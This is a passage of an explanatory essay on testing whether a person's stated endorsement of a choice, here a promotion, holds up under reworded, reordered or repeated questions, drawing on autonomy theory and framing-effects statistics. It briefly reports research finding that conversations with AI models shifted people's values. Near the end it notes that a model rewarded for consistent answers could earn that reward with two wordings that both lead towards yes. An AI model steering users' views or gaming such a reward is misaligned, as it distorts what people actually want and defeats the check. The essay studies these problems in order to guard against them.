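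David Sobel raised a problem for this idea in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). Knowing what a life is like seems to require living it, and nobody can live two lives at once. If the adviser lives them one after the other, she brings her memories of the first to the second. Those memories change the second life, and they make some lives impossible to sample, such as that of someone who has no idea she could have lived differently. Her memories could be erased after each life and restored at the end, but Sobel doubts that a person who suddenly remembered many incompatible lives could compare them well.

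In "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), Connie Rosati adds that what someone learns from an experience depends on her character and past experiences. An adviser who could appreciate every possible life might have to be so unlike the woman that it is unclear why the woman should care what the adviser wants.

A small calculation shows how order could decide the adviser's view. On the earlier scale from −10 to +10, suppose that she starts at 0 and that each life moves her halfway from her present view to the view that life favours. The life in the department favours +8 and the life at home favours −8:

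| Order | View after the first life | View after the second life |
|---|---|---|
| Department, then home | +4 | −2 |
| Home, then department | −4 | +2 |

Both advisers have lived the same two lives, yet one would advise the woman against the promotion and the other would advise her to take it. This is *path dependence*, an order effect that more information doesn't remove. An adviser who instead averaged the two lives would end at 0 in either order. But we would need a reason to think an ideal adviser should respond to lives by averaging them, and an average of 0 would not tell the woman what to do.

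Joe Carlsmith, who later helped to write *Claude's Constitution*, discusses this problem in "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021). There are many ways to idealise a person, and the resulting selves may disagree. He doubts that facts about her present attitudes always settle which self has authority, and thinks she may at some point have to decide what to be guided by. On that view, she still has to make the decision herself, though imagined advisers can inform it.

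### Which reflections should count

A defender of the test could restrict *Q* until the remaining prompts all produce the same answer. Whether this is circular depends on the standard for removing prompts. Christman excludes reflection under drugs, under torture or intimidation, or after an education that left no room for questions. We can recognise all of these without knowing what the person endorses. This is also true of mistakes as Bernheim defines them, as misunderstandings of what an option leads to. If the woman thinks the job would take two evenings a week and it would take four, we can discount her yes without deciding what she really wants. But all five prompts meet these standards, so removing prompts this way would still leave different answers.

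Other standards would remove the split but beg the question. Christman also describes distorting factors as ones that guarantee a particular result. Taken alone, that description would exclude all five prompts, since each settles the woman's answer. He probably means something narrower, since he says that such factors prevent *normal* self-awareness, but then he needs an account of what is normal. According to Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin required that nothing influence a person's identification with a desire in ways that make the process "in some way alien to the individual". To apply this standard, we would already have to know which of the woman's attitudes are her own, which is what we wanted the test to establish.

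Quante finds a similar dilemma in Christman's account. If the standard for imagined reflection comes from the person's own psychology, it may share the distortion we were trying to detect. If it comes from general assumptions about what people need or how they reason, the result may have little to do with her. Christman had already rejected objective standards of good reasons in 1991, arguing that they separate autonomy from the judgements of actual people.

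The most promising restriction is to count only prompts that mention everything the woman has said matters to her. This would exclude all five prompts, which are all one-sided. It isn't circular, because her list doesn't specify which answer she should reach. But five considerations can still be presented in 120 orders, and she might say yes after some and no after others. Her list may also depend on what she was talking about when she made it. So the restriction should reduce disagreement between prompts, but it may not eliminate it.

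Another reply is to accept that some desires have no verdict. This is not circular, because it claims only what the prompts agree on. Christman can accommodate it fairly easily. He thinks everyone has some internal conflict, and a person can be torn and still be autonomous. But he denies that someone is autonomous if they are pulled in opposite directions without admitting it, expressing one desire at one moment and doing the opposite the next. If the woman said yes at her desk and no at bedtime and never noticed, she would come close to this. Learning about the other question would then make her more autonomous, even if it left her undecided.

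Quante would go further and stop treating acceptance as the test. He thinks the capacity to evaluate oneself critically is what matters, whatever the result, and that we should presume people autonomous unless there is a specific reason for doubt. This fits how people treat each other, and would spare the woman from proving anything. But it is unclear whether the existence of the parent question counts as such a reason. If it does, nearly every hard decision could be challenged the same way. Otherwise, the presumption covers a manufactured yes as well as a settled one. That may be acceptable if the issue is whether she has the right to decide, but much less so if an assistant wants to know what she thinks.

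Finally, the woman could choose the conditions herself. The assistant might show her all five prompts and ask which she wants to answer. Christman has some sympathy for this idea. He says that for any process that supposedly undermines autonomy, he can imagine a person who would want her choices formed that way, and if that desire is itself autonomous, we should not call her non-autonomous. But to find out whether her choice of prompt is autonomous, we would need to apply the test again, with a new set of fair ways to ask her which prompt she wants. She might pick the career question at work and the parent question at home. Bernheim and Rangel make the same point about choice in general, since letting someone choose between choice situations only creates another choice situation.

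The regress sometimes stops by itself. The woman might say that a decision like this should start from the children, because they are the ones who can't wait, and she might say so however and wherever the assistant asks. Her own view would then give the assistant a reason to favor her answer to the parent question over her answer to the career question. But her choice of prompt may be no more stable than her view of the promotion.

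If it isn't, she can still pick a prompt and abide by the answer. Christman distinguishes the authority people have because they know the facts about themselves from the authority they have because they are the ones entitled to speak. He thinks that people often lack the first kind and should have the second anyway, and that by taking a position publicly they partly make themselves into people who hold it. Giving the woman this second kind of authority is not circular, because it doesn't depend on her having chosen the correct prompt. But the assistant can then treat her yes only as her decision, not as evidence of what she would have accepted under other fair conditions.

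## Checking whether an answer survives rewording

An assistant can try a few fair conditions, though not every one. A *wording-robustness check* tests whether an answer stays the same when the asker fairly rewords the question, changes its order or asks it later. The asker can run this check without settling which kind of imagined reflection matters most.

### Recording a view and writing the variants

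The check starts with an answer recorded before any discussion. Rahman and colleagues, who found that conversations with AI models temporarily shifted people's values, warn that answers collected straight after a conversation may partly reflect priorities it made prominent. They suggest measuring values beforehand, separately from the conversation, or again later. Before the assistant mentions careers or children, it could ask the woman to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly she endorses wanting the promotion, and let her say she hasn't decided.

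Later questions should differ from the first so that people can't repeat their earlier number, but different questions may not be quite equivalent. Rahman and colleagues used a questionnaire divided into thirds. Average scores on some groups of values differed by up to 0.37 points between thirds, about as much as the conversations shifted people's priorities. The researchers therefore varied the order of the thirds and corrected for the differences. If they had given everyone the same third first, they might have mistaken a difference between questions for a change in people's priorities.

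The next step is to write variants that differ in one respect at a time:

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Do you stand behind wanting to take this job? | Do you stand behind wanting to turn this job down? |
| Order | You mentioned the new job and your evenings at home. Do you stand behind wanting the job? | You mentioned your evenings at home and the new job. Do you stand behind wanting the job? |
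| Role | Thinking of the career you have worked for, do you stand behind this? | Thinking of the parent you want to be, do you stand behind this? |
| Whether it names a role | Either of the role questions | Do you stand behind wanting this promotion? |

Asking the opposite question catches people who tend to agree with whatever they are asked. If the woman says yes to both versions, at least one yes is unreliable. But a no to the second version doesn't amount to a yes to the first, because she may not stand behind either choice.

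If a variant contains an assumption she may not share, such as that she deserves more recognition, the writer should remove that assumption before the check begins.

Survey designers often test questions in *cognitive interviews*. The interviewer has someone answer a question, then asks her to restate the question in her own words and say what she was thinking about. One person might take "stand behind" to mean "would you defend this to your family?" and another "do you still want this?" If the career wording encourages the first interpretation and the parent wording the second, people may answer differently because they understood the question differently. The interviewer can also show people both wordings and ask whether either seems slanted. These people should not take part in the main check, since explaining an answer can change it.

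The asker then assigns the variants to users at random, which survey researchers call a *split ballot*. Schuman and Presser used one to compare "forbid" and "allow". A researcher needs about 40 people per wording for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 70% versus 40%, and nearly 400 for a gap of 60% versus 50%. A developer with many users could easily reach these numbers, but a small study would miss all but the largest effects.

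Software can already handle the random assignment. *Mic Drop or Data Flop* (2025), a review of AI systems that interview people by voice, describes one that gave a 123-question survey and could randomise the order of questions and answer options. None of the review's three studies of such systems reported the interviewer inventing questions or asking them out of order. An assistant that makes up a new question in each conversation would be harder to check, because nobody would know which wordings to compare.

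### What two wordings reveal about a group

Suppose, using the earlier invented figures, that 70% of users affirm the promotion when asked the career question (wording A) and 40% of comparable users affirm it when asked the parent question (wording B). A natural response is to combine the answers, which gives 55% overall if half of the users get each wording. Bloem and Rahman (2024) argue in *What I say depends on how you ask* that randomising how statements are framed can help with bias in measured attitudes.

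The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck show in *The analysis of survey data with framing effects* (2018) that the figure you get by combining the answers generally doesn't measure anything useful. The 55% depends partly on the users and partly on how many of them got each wording. If nine in ten had got the career question, the figure would have been 67%.

They propose looking only at people whose answer doesn't depend on the wording. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2020, explain how to do this even if each person answers only once. Suppose that nobody would affirm the promotion only under the parent wording. Then:

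- The 40% who say yes to the parent question would also say yes to the career question, so 40% always affirm.
- The 30% who say no to the career question would also say no to the parent question, so 30% never affirm.
- The remaining 30% follow the wording.

Among the 70% who are consistent, 40/70, or 57%, affirm. If *A* and *B* are the shares saying yes to each wording, the general formula is

*share of consistent people who affirm = B / (B + 1 − A)*

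The method works because only consistent people go against the answer a wording encourages. Anyone who says yes to the parent question would also have said yes to the career question, but someone who says yes to the career question might have said no to the parent question.

Even a difference as small as that between 55% and 57% can matter. Goldin and Reck give the example of a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. Suppose the threshold is two-thirds, and 50% of voters would support the proposal under either wording, 20% would oppose it under either and 30% would follow the wording. If half of the voters got each wording, the proposal would fail with 65% of the vote, even though 71% of the consistent voters support it.

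The formula also needs a fairly large sample. With 100 users per wording, the 57% estimate has the usual margin of error of about 9 points in either direction, so we couldn't be confident that most consistent users affirm the promotion.

### What the method assumes

Goldin and Reck assume that the wording doesn't change what people actually prefer, and that who gets which wording is unrelated to how they would answer. They also assume that people who give the same answer whatever the wording are right about what they prefer, and that the wording sways everyone whose answer depends on it in the same direction.

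Random assignment ensures that the second assumption holds. The first is more doubtful in the promotion case. Goldin and Reck point out that someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't showing a framing effect, because the season affects which one she prefers. If the woman really has one stance as a professional and another as a parent, her role may likewise affect what she prefers, rather than being an irrelevant detail of wording. The 57% would then describe people whose professional and parental stances agree.

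The third assumption fails when the same influence biases answers to both wordings. If the assistant had spent ten minutes making the job sound exciting, many users might say yes to both questions for that reason. They would count as consistent, and the formula would treat their answers as accurate. Only a comparison with users who hadn't had that conversation could reveal the problem.

The fourth assumption could fail too. One mother might say yes to the parent question because the salary would pay for university, and no to the career question because she dislikes climbing the ladder. If 10 in 100 users were like her, the same 70% and 40% would come from these groups:

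| How users would answer | If nobody affirms only under B | If 10% affirm only under B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 40% | 30% |
| No to both | 30% | 20% |
| Yes only to the career question (A) | 30% | 40% |
| Yes only to the parent question (B) | 0% | 10% |
| Share of consistent users who affirm | 57% | 60% |

The formula would still give 57%, which is too low but closer to 60% than the combined figure of 55%. More generally, Goldin and Reck prove that if the formula gives more than half, the true share among consistent people is at least that high. *Framing Effects in Survey Research* (2016), an earlier version of their survey paper, also describes the adjusted figure as biased in such cases but less biased than the conventional one.

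None of this shows what the 30% whose answers change with the wording endorse. If they all have a stance that the wording sometimes hides, the share of all users who endorse the promotion could be from 40% to 70%. If we also drop the fourth assumption, it could be from 10% to 100%. Someone who thinks the 30% have no stance can consider only the consistent users, and Goldin and Reck cite Fischhoff for this view.

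Going further requires an assumption about how the two groups are related. Goldin and Reck show how much the choice of assumption matters, using data from a large American employer. When new employees had to sign up for a pension plan, 49.1% joined, and when the employer enrolled them automatically, 85.9% stayed in. By the formula, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those wanted to be enrolled. If the others had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, 70.9% of them wanted to be enrolled. If people instead accepted the default mainly when they had little at stake, the estimate falls to 56.1%.

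Another approach is to change how easily people are swayed, for example by giving some of them more time to think. Suppose that users who have a day to think affirm the promotion 55% of the time under the career wording and 45% under the parent wording. By the same reasoning, 45% always affirm, 45% never do and 10% follow the wording. The extra time therefore makes another 20 in 100 users consistent, compared with answering at once. Only 5 of those 20 (25%) endorse the promotion, compared with 57% of the users who were consistent without extra time.

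This calculation works only if the extra time affects how easily the wording sways people, not what they prefer. That may be reasonable for a pension form, where more time lets someone act on a preference she already has. But if the users had no stance and spent the day forming one, the extra time created the preference the researcher was trying to measure.

### What repeated answers reveal about one person

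An assistant talking to the woman can't tell from group figures whether she is one of the people whose answers change with the wording. But it can ask her several questions, and each yes should make it more likely that she already held the endorsement.

The figures in this example are again invented. Half of users already endorse wanting the promotion, and they say yes to any fair wording with probability 0.95. The other half have no stance, and they say yes to a wording that leads towards yes with probability 0.7. After one yes to such a wording, the probability that the woman holds the endorsement rises from 0.50 to

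*(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.58*

If she says yes to three such wordings, and her answers are independent apart from any stance she holds, the probability is

*0.95³ / (0.95³ + 0.7³) = 0.71*

If people without a stance say yes to balanced wordings half the time, three yeses raise the probability that someone has a stance to 0.87. Each yes multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, compared with 0.95/0.7, or about 1.36, for leading wordings. To become 95% sure, the assistant would need five yeses to balanced wordings or ten to leading ones.

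A yes is most informative when the question's wording leads towards no. Suppose people without a stance say yes to the parent question with probability 0.3. A single yes to that question then raises the probability that the woman has a stance to 0.76, which is higher than three yeses to wordings that lead towards yes would raise it. So if the assistant has already asked about her career and can ask only one more question, it should ask about her children.

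If she says no to a wording that leads her towards yes, the assistant's probability that she holds the endorsement falls from 0.50 to 0.14, because people who hold it would rarely say no to that wording.

These calculations break down if she remembers her first answer. Suppose that whenever the assistant asks again, there is an 80% chance that she simply repeats what she said first, and otherwise she answers afresh. A person without a stance who has said yes to a balanced wording will then say yes to the next one with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Someone who holds the endorsement will do so with probability 0.99. The two are now hard to tell apart:

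| The woman's answers | Wordings that lead towards yes | Balanced wordings |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Three yeses, each answered afresh | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Three yeses, with an 80% chance of repeating the first answer | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Three yeses, always repeating the first answer | 0.58 | 0.66 |

If she always repeats her first answer, three yeses provide no more evidence than one. An assistant that treated them as independent would be 87% sure when it should be 66% sure.

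Answers can also depend on each other even when the person doesn't remember her earlier ones. Three questions about her salary, her title and her department may all make her think about work, so they are closer to one question than to three. The assistant should choose wordings that bring different things to mind.

Even without these problems, a high probability would not show that she held the endorsement before anyone asked. The example leaves out people who had no view but would answer yes after thinking through any fair wording of the question. Rewording can't distinguish them from people with a settled stance.

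### When asking again changes the answer

Repeating a question can suggest that the first answer was wrong. In a standard test of children's reasoning, an adult shows a child two equal rows of counters, asks whether they have the same number, spreads one row out and asks again. In 1974, Susan Rose and Marion Blank found that six-year-olds made fewer mistakes if the adult asked only after moving the counters. Some of the children who were asked twice may have changed a correct answer because they thought the adult wanted a different one. Adults are probably less deferential, but the woman might still wonder why an assistant was asking her again.

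The assistant could tell her in advance that it asks everyone about important decisions in two ways. She would then have less reason to think it disapproved of her first answer. But she would also know it would compare her answers, and people generally like to be consistent, so she might make the second agree with the first.

Researchers can estimate how much of a change comes from repetition by asking some people exactly the same question again. Suppose 12 in 100 people change their answer when they get the same wording a month later, and 35 in 100 change it when they get the other wording. Forgetting, second thoughts and repetition could explain 12 of those 35 changes, which would leave about 23 due to the wording.

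The opposite problem is harder to notice, because a stance that someone formed when first asked may last and keep her later answers the same. To test for this, researchers could ask half of the users the career question and the other half the parent question, then ask everyone the version without a role a month later. If about 55% of both groups said yes, the effect of the first wording would have faded. If the figures were 66% and 44%, the first question would still be affecting the answers of groups that started out alike. Many people in both groups would have given the same answer twice, and each would look settled to an assistant that saw only her own answers.

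It is hard to know how long to wait. After five minutes the woman will remember what she said, and after a month she may have talked to her manager, sent the application or found a childminder. The shifts that Rahman and colleagues measured had disappeared by the next task, so even a short break spent on something else might remove some temporary influences. For the promotion, it would be sensible to wait until the next day, before she sends the application. The assistant could then ask the question it didn't ask the first time, and whether anything has changed.

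### Software that checks questions for leading wording

An assistant asks too many questions for people to read them all, so developers have begun to automate part of the checking. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment for AI systems that conduct research interviews. One part of it uses an AI model to count how often an interviewer suggests a desired answer, embeds an assumption or steers the participant. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with human experts was 0.70, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.68. An automated check may therefore be about as good as an expert's, but experts often disagree about which questions are leading.

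The AI interviewers talk to simulated participants, which saves the cost of recruiting people for every test. Ivey and colleagues compared the results with 15 studies of real people, which used five interviewers, three topics and 450 participants. Interviewers that did well in the simulations also tended to do well with people, with an average correlation of 0.86 across 12 measures.

*SparkMe* (2026) presents another AI interviewer and automatically audits its questions. The audit rates each question for "cleanness", meaning how well it avoids leading the person, and placed only a few in the lowest category. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) describes related experiments in which GPT-4o judged whether human interviewers' questions contained common mistakes, and wrote its own questions with instructions to avoid them.

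These tools examine questions, whereas a wording-robustness check examines answers. An assistant could ask the woman ten questions about her career, none of which suggests an answer or assumes anything false, and score perfectly on avoiding leading questions without ever asking about her children. An audit of single questions could miss this, so the auditor would also have to check which of her concerns the whole conversation left out.

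Simulated participants have a further limitation. Ivey and colleagues give each one 200 memories, including six about the interview topic, and test how well the interviewer draws these out. This is a reasonable test for interviews about what happened to people. But the memories exist before the interview starts, so the test cannot measure how often a question creates the view it is supposed to draw out.

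The same assumption affects how some developers train models to ask questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained one model to ask about people's taste in films and another to play the user. The simulated user answers from a fixed profile, or says "I don't know" if the profile doesn't cover the question. The aim is to recover as much of the profile as possible, starting with general questions and moving on to specific ones. This training doesn't penalize slanted questions, because the wording of a question can't change a fixed profile. It also doesn't test whether the order of questions matters, because the general ones always come first.

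Developers could instead have a model ask people questions, and reward it when its question gets the same answers as a differently worded one. But if both wordings encouraged people to say yes, the answers would agree and the model would still get the reward. At least one of the comparison questions would have to encourage the opposite answer, and someone other than the model would have to write it.
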